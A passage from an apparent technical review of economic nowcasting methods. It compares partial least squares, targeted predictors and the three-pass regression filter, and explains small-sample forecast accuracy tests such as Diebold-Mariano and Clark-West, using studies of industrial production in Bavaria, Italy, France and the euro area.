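The columns with 20% are probably more realistic for a noisy target such as monthly production growth. In those columns, partial least squares does worse with up to 50 observations, by as much as 12%, and better with 100 or more. At 100 observations, about eight years of monthly data, the advantage is only 3–4%. The artificial factors have no persistence, so the same number of months of real data may well contain less information.

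Girardi and colleagues found a similar pattern for Italian production. They compared several ways of calculating the factor, and partial least squares beat the methods based on principal components only with a large estimation window. A forecaster with four or five years of usable data therefore has little reason to choose partial least squares.

Choosing the number of factors raises the same problem. Criteria such as Bai and Ng's are designed to estimate the number of factors in the panel, but the forecaster needs to know how many of them help to predict output. Groen and Kapetanios tried choosing the number by cross-validation. They forecast the last 20 observations of the estimation sample with one to eight factors and kept the number that gave the smallest errors. With 50 series, one true factor and 200 observations, cross-validation cut the relative RMSFE from 0.89 to 0.48 in the low-noise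 case. With 50 observations and a noisy target, it raised the ratio from 1.01 to 1.08. Twenty forecasts are too few to choose reliably among eight models when the target is mostly noise.

Using too many factors can cancel the advantage of partial least squares over ordinary regression. Cubadda and Guardabascio simulated 80 observations with 20 predictors, of which only two combinations mattered. In forecasts one period ahead, partial least squares with one factor had an RMSFE of 1.02 relative to an autoregression. With eight factors the ratio was 1.10, the same as for an ordinary regression on all 20 predictors. The autoregression was more accurate than every version at that horizon.

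Groen and Kapetanios compared partial least squares with principal components on actual US data, using 105 monthly series from 1960 to 2006 and starting their test in 1972. They found no significant difference in forecasting industrial production one month ahead, but partial least squares was clearly better three months ahead. The one-month result is more relevant to nowcasting, and it gives no strong reason to prefer either method. Their panel also contained far more than surveys, so the results provide little evidence of how useful the survey factor is alongside electricity data.

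### Choosing the series first

Targeted predictors are another way to use the target variable when building the factors. The forecaster first drops the series that do not help to predict output, then computes ordinary principal components from the rest. Jushan Bai and Serena Ng proposed this method in 2008, with two kinds of rule for selecting the series.

- A hard threshold tests the series one at a time. The forecaster regresses output on its own past and a single balance, and keeps the balance if its coefficient is significant enough.
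- A soft threshold considers the series jointly, with a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Of two nearly identical balances, it tends to keep only one. The elastic net, a common version, is more willing to keep both.

In the three-balance example, a hard threshold that requires a correlation of at least 0.2 keeps all three balances, and their first principal component explains only 10% of output. A threshold of 0.4 keeps only overtime, which explains 25%. A soft threshold might keep overtime and order books, which together explain 34% in a regression, one percentage point less than all three. Computing a single principal component from these two would be a bad idea, though, because they are unrelated and have no common movement for it to capture. Selection removes useless series but does not change how principal components weight those that remain.

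Bulligan, Marcellino and Venditti (2015), in *Forecasting economic activity with targeted predictors*, used several selection techniques to reduce a large panel of monthly indicators. They then either computed principal components from the selected series or narrowed the list further with general-to-specific selection. Both methods gave accurate forecasts of Italian GDP and its main demand components in the current quarter, beating naive forecasts and comparing well with factor models that used every available series. The results also held for the euro area and its largest members. In their earlier working paper, *Forecasting economic activity with higher frequency targeted predictors* (2012), the bridge equation did well enough to suggest that the choice of indicators matters at least as much as whether they are then combined into factors.

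Kitlinski and an de Meulen applied the idea to bridge equations without factors. In *The Role of Targeted Predictors for Nowcasting GDP with Bridge Models*, they averaged the forecasts of many equations for euro-area GDP between 2005 and 2013. Preselecting the indicators with hard and soft thresholds improved the forecasts, mostly during economic crises. The list had to be long enough to include all the relevant information, but adding more indicators after that made the forecasts worse, especially if they made the mix unbalanced. For example, if the list has 40 regional order-book series and one series for export orders, the average forecast mostly reflects the order books.

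Estimating factors probably takes fewer series than forecasters once assumed. Cubadda and Guardabascio cite several studies in which 20 to 40 series were enough. In one, forecasts from 40 carefully chosen series were as good as forecasts from 147. In another, the best forecasts for the seven largest European economies used 12 to 22 series. A national business survey split by industry already provides more series than that, so adding a regional breakdown is unlikely to help much.

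Selection and partial least squares both reduce the influence of useless series, but partial least squares gives them small weights while selection gives them none. Selection adds less noise when many series are useless, but it can discard a series that would have been useful in combination with others. Like partial least squares, it depends on estimated correlations, so it is no more reliable with 48 months of data.

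### The three-pass regression filter

Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt proposed a close relative of partial least squares that uses nothing but ordinary regressions. The Banque de France now has a version for French GDP, which André and Bessec (2024) describe in *A Mixed-Frequency Factor Model for Nowcasting French GDP*. The three passes are:

1. For each series, run a regression over time of the series on the target. The slope measures how strongly the series moves with the target.
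2. For each month, run a regression across the series, with that month's values as the dependent variable and the slopes from the first pass as the explanatory variable. The coefficient is the factor's value in that month.
3. Regress the target on the factor, and on its own past values if needed.

The second pass can include months for which the target is not yet available, so the method is convenient for nowcasting. The factor is high in months when the survey is strong mainly in the series with high slopes.

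The constant in the second pass can weaken the factor when the slopes are all positive and similar. In the three-balance example, the slopes are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, so the constant absorbs most of the common rise or fall, and the factor mainly reflects the difference between overtime and the other two balances. It explains only 2% of output's variance. If plans enter with the opposite sign, so that the slopes are 0.3, −0.3 and 0.5, the share rises to 27%. Partial least squares gives 32% either way. The filter is therefore poorly suited to a panel that contains only balances with positive slopes, and better suited to one that includes stocks and unemployment, which have negative slopes.

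André and Bessec's panel is of the latter kind, with 60 monthly indicators from 1995 to 2023, including surveys, production indices, financial data and foreign data. GDP is quarterly, so they run the first pass on quarterly values and the second on monthly ones. The five indicators with the largest weights at the end of the sample all come from the Banque de France's own surveys: the monthly changes in manufacturing output, deliveries and orders, the change in demand for services, and expected activity in services. Financial variables have low weights.

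The final equation resembles a factor-augmented bridge model, except that the factor includes the hard data. At the end of the quarter, the coefficients are −0.45 on the previous quarter's GDP growth and 0.69 on the factor. One month into the quarter, the factor's coefficient is 0.58, because an early survey predicts the whole quarter less well.

They tested the model on 48 quarters between 2010 and 2023, leaving out 2020 and 2021. The comparison model, MIBA, is the bank's existing equation, which uses a few selected balances from the manufacturing survey. The table gives the RMSFE in percentage points of quarterly growth.

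| Information up to | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.308 |
| MIBA, selected balances | 0.213 | 0.184 | 0.169 |
| Three-pass filter | 0.179 | 0.174 | 0.172 |
| Average of MIBA and filter | 0.186 | 0.173 | 0.166 |

The filter helped most early in the quarter, when it reduced MIBA's error by 16%. By the end of the quarter, a few well-chosen balances did slightly better. Over all 48 quarters, only the average of the two models had a significantly lower RMSFE than MIBA, and only in the first two months, at the 10% level. The simulation used revised data, so it may overstate the filter's accuracy, since half of the filter's 60 series are subject to revision.

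Several changes to the filter made it less accurate. A second factor raised the error by 11% in the first month. Preselecting 30 series with an elastic net raised it by 13% in the second month, and André and Bessec think this is because the filter's weights already select among the series. They add that selection might help in a larger panel, since theirs contained only well-established predictors. Shifting late series forward to line up with the others raised the errors by 17–18% in the first two months, compared with filling each gap with a forecast from the series' own past.

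### Persistent factors

A nowcast two months ahead of the last official figure depends on movements that last from one month to the next. Rauhala (2026), in *Forecasting With Dynamic Factor Models Estimated by Partial Least Squares*, uses this idea to estimate the factors of a state-space model. Ordinary partial least squares has one target, but Rauhala makes every series in the panel a target and uses the previous months' values of all the series as predictors. The method then finds combinations of past values that have a high covariance with combinations of current ones. A factor that moves many series in one month and then disappears, such as a strike or a cold spell, gets no weight, whereas principal components would include it if it were large enough. The Kalman filter then fills in missing months.

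Rauhala simulated data with three factors, only one of which persisted, and used each method to estimate a single factor. With 50 series and 100 periods, the partial least squares factor captured 81% of the variation in the persistent factor, while the factor from maximum likelihood, the usual method, captured 24%. Relative to a forecast that always uses the average, the forecast error was 0.89 for partial least squares and 0.97 for maximum likelihood. When all three factors persisted and the models included all three, maximum likelihood had a slightly lower relative error, 0.65 against 0.66.

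The test on actual data covered forecasts of Finnish GDP from 2007 to 2023, with 44 predictors and a rolling window of 137 months. The bridge equation used only the European Commission's economic sentiment indicator. Both factor models in the table have one factor.

| RMSFE, months before the quarter's end | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2007–2023** | | | | |
| Partial least squares | 1.46 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.47 |
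| Maximum likelihood | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Bridge equation | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.96 | 1.61 |
| **2007–2019** | | | | |
| Partial least squares | 1.32 | 1.21 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Bridge equation | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.34 |

Over the full period, partial least squares had the smallest error in every column. Without the pandemic the gap is much smaller, and for forecasts made three months before the quarter's end, the only horizon that Rauhala tested formally, none of the three models was significantly better than another. Partial least squares also had a smaller error one month before the end of the quarter than at the end, when more data were available. Having less data should not improve a forecast, so differences of about 0.1 between models are probably small enough to be due to chance.

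Using three factors instead of one generally made the partial least squares models worse, as a second factor had done for French GDP. For a short monthly series such as Italian production, it is sensible to start with a single factor and add others only if they improve forecasts for months not used in the estimation.

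## Testing forecast accuracy with few observations

A relative RMSFE below 1 does not prove that a model is better than its benchmark. Studies of industrial production often test forecasts on fewer than a hundred months, and in samples that small, chance alone can move the ratio by several percentage points. The way the researcher simulates past forecasts can move it by as much.

### Setting up the replay

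In *Forecasting Regional Industrial Production with High-Frequency Electricity Consumption Data*, Lehmann and Möhrle (2022) used data for Bavaria from January 2008 to December 2019 and estimated each equation on the first 48 months. This left 96 nowcasts to evaluate, starting with January 2012. A first sample of 96 months would have made the early estimates more reliable but left only 48 nowcasts.

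The length of the estimation sample matters because every estimated coefficient adds noise to the forecast. Estimating k coefficients from R months raises the expected squared error by a fraction of roughly k/R. Suppose a researcher compares a survey equation with three coefficients to an autoregression with a constant and twelve lags, of which only the first matters. With 48 months, estimation noise raises the RMSFE of the survey equation by 3% and that of the autoregression by 13%. The relative RMSFE would be about 0.91 even if the survey contained no information about output. A benchmark with a single lag, which Lehmann and Möhrle used, avoids this distortion.

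A recursive estimation window grows by a month each time. A rolling window keeps a fixed length, such as 60 months, by dropping the oldest month when it adds a new one. It adapts faster if the link between the survey and output changes, but the estimation noise never shrinks. A model with ten coefficients loses about 8% of its accuracy with a 60-month window and 4% with a 120-month window, so long windows favour large models. For Italian production, partial least squares beat principal components only with a large window. A researcher who tries several lengths and reports the best one makes the model look better than it is.

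A replay of past forecasts also has to use only the data that had been published by each forecast date. Lehmann and Möhrle dated every nowcast to the end of the month, when that month's new orders figures were still six weeks from publication. If they had lined up all the series by the month they describe, new orders would have looked far more useful than they could have been in practice. The error can also favour the benchmark, as in the electricity study for Italy, Germany and Spain, which gave its benchmark a production figure that was not yet public.

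Factors, standardised series and seasonal adjustments also contain estimates, so the researcher should recompute them every month using only the data available by then. Margaritella and Stauskas (2024), in *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings*, point out that the simulation code behind one accuracy test appears to estimate the factors only once, over the whole test period. If so, each forecast uses data from later months.

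Lehmann and Möhrle found no earlier vintages for Bavaria, so their replay used revised figures. The choice of vintage matters for the figures being forecast as well as for the inputs. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, use about 90 quarters of data to replicate an evaluation of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economists' forecasts. The nowcasts' RMSFE was 0.81 times that of an autoregression when measured against the first release of output growth (p = 0.02), and 0.88 times when measured against the figures published a quarter later (p = 0.07). Researchers should therefore choose the release before looking at the results.

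### The Diebold-Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. Call the benchmark's error in month t e₁ₜ and the survey model's error e₂ₜ. The loss differential

dₜ = e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ²

is positive in months when the survey model was closer. With P months in the test and an average differential of d̄, the statistic is

DM = √P · d̄/σ̂,  with  σ̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁)

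Here h is the number of steps ahead, γ̂₀ is the variance of the loss differentials, and γ̂ⱼ is the covariance between differentials j months apart. The sum stops at h − 1 because the errors of good h-step-ahead forecasts overlap for h − 1 months. If both models are equally accurate on average, the statistic follows a standard normal distribution in long samples, so a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

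In short samples the statistic exceeds these limits too often. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997:

DM* = DM · √[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P)/P]

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997) corrected the Diebold-Mariano statistic for small samples and replaced the normal distribution with a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom, where P is the number of forecasts. For a nowcast two steps ahead, the correction multiplies the statistic by 0.98 with 96 months and by 0.92 with 18. The two-sided 5% critical value rises from 1.96 to 1.99 with 96 months and to 2.11 with 18.

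### A worked example

In the Bavarian study, the benchmark has an RMSFE of 1.9 percentage points, and the model with the best survey indicator has an RMSFE 0.92 times as large. We assume that both models' errors are normal with mean zero and uncorrelated from month to month, and that their errors in the same month have a correlation ρ of 0.8.

1. The survey model's RMSFE is 0.92 × 1.9 = 1.75, so the average loss differential is 1.9² − 1.75² = 0.55.
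2. For normal errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the variance of the loss differential is 2(σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ − 2ρ²σ₁²σ₂²). This is 16.5, which gives a standard deviation of 4.06.
3. With 96 months, DM = √96 × 0.55/4.06, or about 1.3.

An 8% improvement measured over eight years is therefore not significant. With the 18 months that Bruno and Lupi had for their euro-area forecasts, the statistic would be about 0.6. Reaching 1.96 would take about 205 months, or 17 years.

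Even then, the test would detect the improvement only about half the time, because the statistic varies around its expected value. The chance of a significant result is about 27% with 96 months of data and 9% with 18. For an 80% chance, the researcher would need around 420 months.

The table shows how the statistic depends on the correlation between the two models' errors.

| Correlation | DM, 18 months | DM, 96 months | Months needed to reach 1.96 |
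|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 560 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 420 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 1.34 | 205 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.81 | 110 |
| 0.95 | 1.06 | 2.45 | 60 |

When a strike or a long weekend causes the same miss in both models, it cancels out of the loss differential, so models that share most of their errors are easier to compare. Studies rarely report the correlation between the two models' errors, although a reader needs it to judge an RMSFE ratio such as 0.92. The RMSFE of 1.9 points doesn't affect the statistic, which depends on the ratio of the two RMSFEs and not on their level. With a correlation of 0.8 and 96 months of data, the ratio would have to be about 0.88 for the statistic to reach 1.96.

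These assumptions mostly make the statistic larger than it would be in practice. Real forecast errors include more extreme misses than a normal distribution implies, which makes the loss differentials more variable and the statistic smaller. Autocorrelation usually lowers the statistic too. If each loss differential carried over 30% of the previous month's, the long-run variance would be 1.86 times the ordinary variance, and the statistic would drop from 1.3 to 1.0.

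### Estimating the long-run variance

The long-run variance σ² is the variance of the loss differentials plus twice the sum of their covariances at every distance in time. With 96 months there are 95 covariances, and the one for months 90 apart rests on only six pairs. The researcher has to leave out the distant ones or give them less weight. Bartlett weights, a common choice, fall in a straight line from 1 to zero at a distance of M months, called the bandwidth. If M is small, the estimate misses some of the autocorrelation and is usually too low, and if M is large, it includes many covariances that are mostly noise. The unweighted sum in the original formula can be negative.

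The usual critical value of 1.96 treats σ̂ as if it were the true value. Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang developed an alternative, fixed-smoothing asymptotics, in which the bandwidth is a fixed fraction b = M/P of the sample. The noise in σ̂ then remains in the theory however long the sample is, and the critical values are higher to allow for it. With Bartlett weights, the 5% critical value is approximately

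1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³

Shin and Schor recommend a bandwidth of 1.3√P, rounded up, where P is the number of months. For 96 months the bandwidth is 13 and the critical value is 2.37, and for 18 months the bandwidth is 6 and the critical value is 2.98.

One simulation study generated pairs of equally accurate forecasts with 75 observations and counted how often each test wrongly found a difference. A correct test would do so 5% of the time.

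| False rejections (%) | 1 step ahead | 3 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold-Mariano | 4.7 | 6.1 | 16.0 |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 4.2 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| Large bandwidth, usual critical value | 9.9 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| Large bandwidth, fixed-smoothing critical value | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

The larger bandwidth helps only when combined with the higher critical value. The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction is probably good enough for nowcasts one or two steps ahead if the loss differentials have little autocorrelation. All the tests had low power. With 75 observations and one-step forecasts, none detected a real difference more than 13% of the time after Shin and Schor adjusted for false rejections.

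Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, concluded that part of professional forecasters' apparent advantage over a random walk was spurious, especially in recent years. Shin and Schor calculate a Diebold-Mariano statistic of 2.79 for the professional nowcasts of US output growth from 2007 to 2016, a sample of 40 quarters. That looks clearly significant, but with their recommended bandwidth the statistic is 2.26, below the fixed-smoothing critical value of 2.64. The difference was significant only at the three smallest bandwidths.

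### When the larger model contains the benchmark

A bridge equation with a survey factor becomes an autoregression if the coefficients on the factor and the hard indicators are zero. The autoregression is therefore nested in the bridge equation, and the Diebold-Mariano test has two problems when used to compare nested models.

If the survey is useless, its estimated coefficient in the larger model is still never exactly zero. This adds noise to the forecasts, so the larger model will on average have a higher RMSFE than the benchmark. The test is therefore biased against the larger model and rarely detects useful surveys. When the survey is useless, the two models' errors also become identical as the estimation sample grows, so both d̄ and its variance shrink towards zero and the statistic no longer follows a normal distribution.

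Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, remove the expected noise. Let ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ be the two forecasts. Since e₂ = e₁ + (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂), the loss differential can be written as

e₁² − e₂² = −2e₁(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂) − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²

If the survey is useless, the first term averages about zero, but the second is always negative. Clark and West add it back and test the average of

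fₜ = e₁ₜ² − [e₂ₜ² − (ŷ₁ₜ − ŷ₂ₜ)²]

The researcher regresses fₜ on a constant and compares the constant's t-statistic with 1.645 for a 5% test. The test is one-sided because the question is only whether the larger model is better. In 48 sets of one-step forecast simulations, tests at the 10% level wrongly rejected the null hypothesis in about 8% of cases with the adjustment and less than 1% without it.

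In the worked example, the average squared difference between the two forecasts is 1.35. Adding this to the 0.55 difference in mean squared error gives 1.91, which raises the statistic for 96 months from 1.3 to 3.9. The statistic would be about 3.0 even if the two models had the same RMSFE. The Clark–West test assesses whether the survey would help a forecaster who knew the true coefficients. A significant result means that the survey contains information about output, but the equation as estimated may still not produce better nowcasts.

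Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White's test compares forecasting methods, including their estimation noise. The null hypothesis is that two methods, each with its own estimation window, will have the same average loss. Coroneo and Iacone explain that the Diebold-Mariano statistic is valid here even with nested models, as long as the window's length is limited. Estimation noise then never disappears, so the variance of the loss difference does not shrink to zero. This test is more useful for a forecaster choosing an equation for next month. It requires a rolling window, so it does not strictly apply to a recursive replay such as Lehmann and Möhrle's.

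### Testing whether forecasts should be combined

A researcher can test for encompassing by regressing e₁ on e₁ − e₂. The coefficient is the second forecast's weight in the best average of the two, and a weight of zero means that the second forecast adds nothing to the first. In the worked example, the best weights are 0.71 for the survey model and 0.29 for the benchmark. The average has a relative RMSFE of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for the survey model alone.

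The Clark-West statistic is algebraically an encompassing test, which is why it can be significant even when the larger model's RMSFE is no lower. Researchers can run the encompassing test in both directions for non-nested models, such as an electricity equation and a survey equation. Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2024), in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples*, found that fixed-smoothing critical values also work for encompassing tests in small samples, in their case for forecasts of whole probability distributions.

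### Robust tests for models with factors

A survey factor complicates the comparison further, because the forecaster must also estimate the factor and does not know how many factors there are. Jean-Yves Pitarakis developed nested-model tests whose statistics do follow a normal distribution. In *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020), he measures the two models' errors over test periods that only partly overlap. For example, the benchmark's squared errors might be averaged over the whole period and the larger model's over the first 65% of it. The difference between the two averages then has some variance even if the models are identical. The encompassing test in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) uses the whole test period but splits it into two unequal parts for one of the averages.

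Pitarakis assumed that the predictors were observed. Margaritella and Stauskas extended the theory to principal component factors, provided the series are not too weakly related to them. Morico and Stauskas (2025), in *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, did the same for factors computed as simple averages of groups of series, such as prices or confidence indicators. Their tests remain valid even if the forecaster uses more averages than there are true factors, or if the series' loadings change at some point.

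Four versions of the test compare an autoregression with a model that adds the averages of up to 11 groups, using quarterly data from 2000 onwards. The table shows the p-values for industrial production. The tests in the last two columns average over many lengths of one model's test period.

| | Encompassing | Accuracy | Accuracy, benchmark's period varied | Accuracy, factor model's period varied |
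|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area | 0.006 | 0.221 | 0.159 | 0.962 |
| Germany | 0.000 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.697 |
| France | 0.001 | 0.097 | 0.058 | 0.988 |
| Italy | 0.793 | 0.096 | 0.062 | 1.000 |
| Spain | 0.895 | 0.352 | 0.328 | 1.000 |

The tests disagree in every country except Spain. The very low p-values of the encompassing test are also less convincing than they look, because in Morico and Stauskas's simulations with the same setting and 100 periods, the test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis about 19% of the time at the 5% level. With 50 periods, the rate was 9% to 25%, depending on where they split the test period.

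The theory also assumes that the variance of the errors stays constant. If the benchmark's test period includes 2020 and the factor model's does not, the benchmark will look worse for reasons unrelated to the survey. The tests are promising for long, calm samples, but a sample of 96 monthly observations that includes a crisis is short and volatile.

### Trying many models and reporting the best

All these tests assume that the researcher chose the two models before seeing the results. A useless model can pass a significance test by chance. If a researcher tests 20 useless models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% level is 64%.

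The relative RMSFE is just as misleading. Suppose that 20 models are exactly as accurate as the benchmark, that all the errors have pairwise correlations of 0.8, and that the test covers 96 months. By a rough calculation, the best of the 20 will typically have a relative RMSFE of about 0.92, or about 0.83 if the test covers only 18 months. The 0.92 in the worked example was the best result from ten survey specifications, and chance alone would typically produce a best result of about 0.94.

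One protection is to test the best model against a higher critical value. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of models, which raises the critical value for 20 models from 1.96 to 3.02. The correction is too strict when the models are similar. Hubrich and West's *Forecast Evaluation of Small Nested Model Sets* compares a benchmark with several larger models at once, using the largest of the Clark-West adjusted t-statistics. *Out of Sample Predictability in Predictive Regressions with Many Predictor Candidates* (2023) takes a similar maximum across equations with one candidate predictor each, which suits a forecaster with dozens of survey balances.

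The model confidence set, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason developed, compares models without a benchmark. The researcher starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the researcher drops the worst model and repeats the test until it no longer rejects equal accuracy. The final set contains the best model with a chosen probability, such as 90%. With few months, the set will usually be large because there is too little data to distinguish the models well. Brunhes-Lesage and Darné (2012), in *Nowcasting the French index of industrial production*, used the method on bridge and factor models and saw an advantage in having several equivalent models rather than relying on one.

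The table matches the tests to the forecaster's question.

| Question | Test | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two published forecasts was more accurate? | Diebold-Mariano with the small-sample correction or fixed-smoothing critical values | Low power below about 200 months |
| Which equation should the forecaster use next month? | Giacomini-White | Needs a rolling window |
| Does the survey contain anything that past production lacks? | Clark-West | Does not show that the RMSFE is lower |
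| Should the forecaster average two forecasts? | Encompassing, in both directions | The estimated weights are noisy |
| Do estimated factors add anything? | Morico-Stauskas | Long samples with stable errors |
| Which of many models are worth keeping? | Model confidence set | Often keeps most of them |

### The weight of a single crisis

Lehmann and Möhrle's benchmark had an RMSFE of 1.9 points over the 96 months to December 2019 and 4.8 points once they added 2020. The twelve months of 2020 account for about 86% of the squared errors over the nine years. In April 2020 production fell by 32.0%, while their electricity equation had predicted a fall of 6.2%. In May production rose by 20.2%, against a prediction of 4.3%. These two months account for roughly 70% of that equation's squared errors.

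Adding 2020 also changed the ranking. The electricity indicator had been more accurate than lorry mileage on Bavarian toll roads, with a relative RMSFE of 0.85 against 0.95. With 2020 included, lorry mileage was more accurate, at 0.67 against 0.73. When Lehmann and Möhrle left out May and June 2020, electricity was the best indicator again. They suspect that their seasonal adjustment had distorted the electricity figures for those months. They may be right, but a researcher who chooses which months to drop after seeing the errors can often produce either ranking.

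A crisis can produce a very low relative RMSFE that is not statistically significant. If one month's loss differential is so large that the others are negligible, the mean differential is that month's value divided by P, and the standard deviation is about the same value divided by √P. The Diebold-Mariano statistic is then close to 1, however large the gain was. Two equally large months give about 1.4, and four give about 2. Studies that include 2020 should therefore report results with and without it, and forecasters should treat the two sets of results as evidence about different situations.

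## What the forecast comparisons show

Business surveys cost forecasters little, so the case for using them depends on how much they improve a nowcast that already uses hard data. A study of Bavaria offers one of the clearest comparisons because it applies the same test to surveys, electricity use, orders and lorry traffic.

### Surveys and electricity in Bavaria

Lehmann and Möhrle obtained the electricity readings of customers who use at least 100,000 kilowatt-hours a year. These are mostly medium-sized and large manufacturers, so the data leave out the households and small businesses that obscure industrial use in national totals. The main test uses figures from two network operators with about 60% of the Bavarian market.

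The survey data come from the ifo Institute in Munich, which runs a large monthly survey of German firms. Lehmann and Möhrle used five of its series for Bavarian manufacturing: firms' current business situation, their expectations for the next six months, the business climate (the geometric mean of those two), production compared with the previous month, and expected production over the next three months.

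The comparison covers three simple equations for monthly production growth. One contains only a constant and the current value of a single indicator. Another adds past values of the indicator, with their number chosen by a statistical criterion. The benchmark is an autoregression with one lag, which has to predict two steps ahead, while the survey and electricity equations use the current month's data.

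The table gives relative RMSFEs for the equation with only the current value. The electricity data Lehmann and Möhrle used for 2018–2019 cover all four Bavarian operators and start only in 2015.

| Indicator | Current month, 2012–2019 | Next month, 2012–2019 | Current month, 2018–2019 | Current month, 2012–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, large Bavarian customers | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
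| Electricity, all of Germany | 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Lorry mileage, Bavaria | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| Lorry mileage, Germany | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| New orders, Bavaria | 1.13 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| ifo business situation | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| ifo business climate | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| ifo business expectations | 0.93 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.78 |
| ifo production, against previous month | 0.94 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.88 |
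| ifo expected production | 0.92 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

Over the 96 months from 2012 to 2019, all five survey series beat the benchmark, but only by 5–8%. Electricity beat it by 15%, cutting the typical error from 1.9 percentage points to about 1.6. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, only electricity's gain is statistically significant.

The differences in forecast accuracy between the five survey series are too small to be meaningful. The question about production compared with the previous month matches the target most closely, yet it did no better than the others. One reason may be that Lehmann and Möhrle used the monthly change in every survey series, although the level is better suited to a question that already asks about growth. The test may therefore understate how useful this question is for forecasting. Adding past values of the survey series made the forecasts less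 accurate for four of the five.

For the following month, no survey series beat the benchmark, including expected production. A firm that plans to raise output over the next three months does not indicate which month the increase will fall in. New orders were the only indicator with a forecast error relative to the benchmark below 1, and only slightly.

The surveys did less well in the shorter test on 2018–2019. All five did worse than the benchmark for the current month, while electricity was still 9% better. For the next month, however, all five beat the benchmark by 3–12%. It is hard to see why a survey should predict next month's output but not this month's, and with only 24 forecasts, chance is the most likely explanation.

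With 2020 included, the three survey series that involve expectations had a relative RMSFE of 0.78, compared with 0.87 and 0.88 for the other two. This gap, like the change in ranking between electricity and lorry mileage, mainly reflects how each indicator behaved during a few months of lockdown.

None of the equations contains both a survey and electricity, so the study ranks the indicators without measuring what a survey adds to electricity. A rough estimate of that gain depends on the correlation between the errors of the best survey equation and those of the electricity equation. If the correlation is 0.8, the best weighted average of the two forecasts has a relative RMSFE of 0.83, compared with 0.85 for electricity alone. If it is 0.7, the relative RMSFE is 0.81, and at 0.92 or more the survey adds nothing. A gain of 2–5% would fit with Marchetti and Parigi's finding for Italy that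 an equation with both kinds of data forecast best.

Electricity also has the advantage that its figures arrive during the month. Lehmann and Möhrle ran a separate test with weekly data for 2016–2019. After one week, the electricity equation was as accurate as the benchmark. Its relative RMSFE was 0.93 after two weeks and 0.90 with the full month. The working paper nevertheless described one week of data as enough for good predictions. The later journal version, *Forecasting regional industrial production with novel high‐frequency electricity consumption data*, raised this to two weeks, which fits these results better. Weekly MIDAS regressions were no better than the benchmark.

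### What early publication is worth

New orders were a poor predictor of the current month's industrial production in Bavaria, probably because they come out as late as the production index. In *A look into the factor model black box*, Bańbura and Rünstler (2006) measured how much such publication delays matter when forecasting euro-area GDP.

Bańbura and Rünstler's dynamic factor model has five factors and 76 monthly series: 32 on real activity, 22 from surveys and 22 from financial markets. At the end of June 2006, the surveys and financial data ran up to June, but industrial production and retail sales ended in April, and some series ended earlier. They reproduced this pattern of gaps in every month of their test. They then repeated the test with an artificial dataset in which all series ran up to the current month, an assumption made in many forecast evaluations.

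The table shows results for nowcasts made in the last month of a quarter, from 1998 to 2005. A group's contribution is the sum of its observations, each multiplied by its weight in the forecast, relative to the average size of the forecast. The contributions add up to more than 100% because some have opposite signs. Factor uncertainty is the part of the expected error that comes from having to estimate the factors.

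| | Actual publication delays | No delays |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribution to the nowcast** | | |
| Surveys | 61% | 35% |
| Financial data | 37% | 29% |
| Real activity | 25% | 52% |
| **Factor uncertainty (percentage points)** | | |
| All data | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Without surveys | 0.068 | 0.023 |
| Without real activity | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| **RMSFE (percentage points)** | | |
| All data | 0.25 | 0.24 |
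| Without surveys | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Without real activity | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Across all seven forecasts for each quarter, the surveys' contribution was 53–63% with the actual publication delays and 28–37% without them. Removing the surveys raised factor uncertainty by 84% with the delays and by only 10% without them. Most of the surveys' value therefore came from showing movements before they appeared in the hard data. A researcher who ignores the delays and lines up all series by the month they describe would conclude that surveys add little.

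The RMSFEs differ much less than the uncertainty figures. The factor uncertainty is 0.037 and the RMSFE is 0.25, so the square of the first is about 2% of the square of the second. Nearly all of the error therefore comes from errors in the model's coefficients and from movements in GDP that the factors would not explain even if the forecaster knew them exactly. Better or earlier indicators can reduce only the small remaining part. The full model's RMSFE was still about 19% lower than that of an autoregression, which was 0.31.

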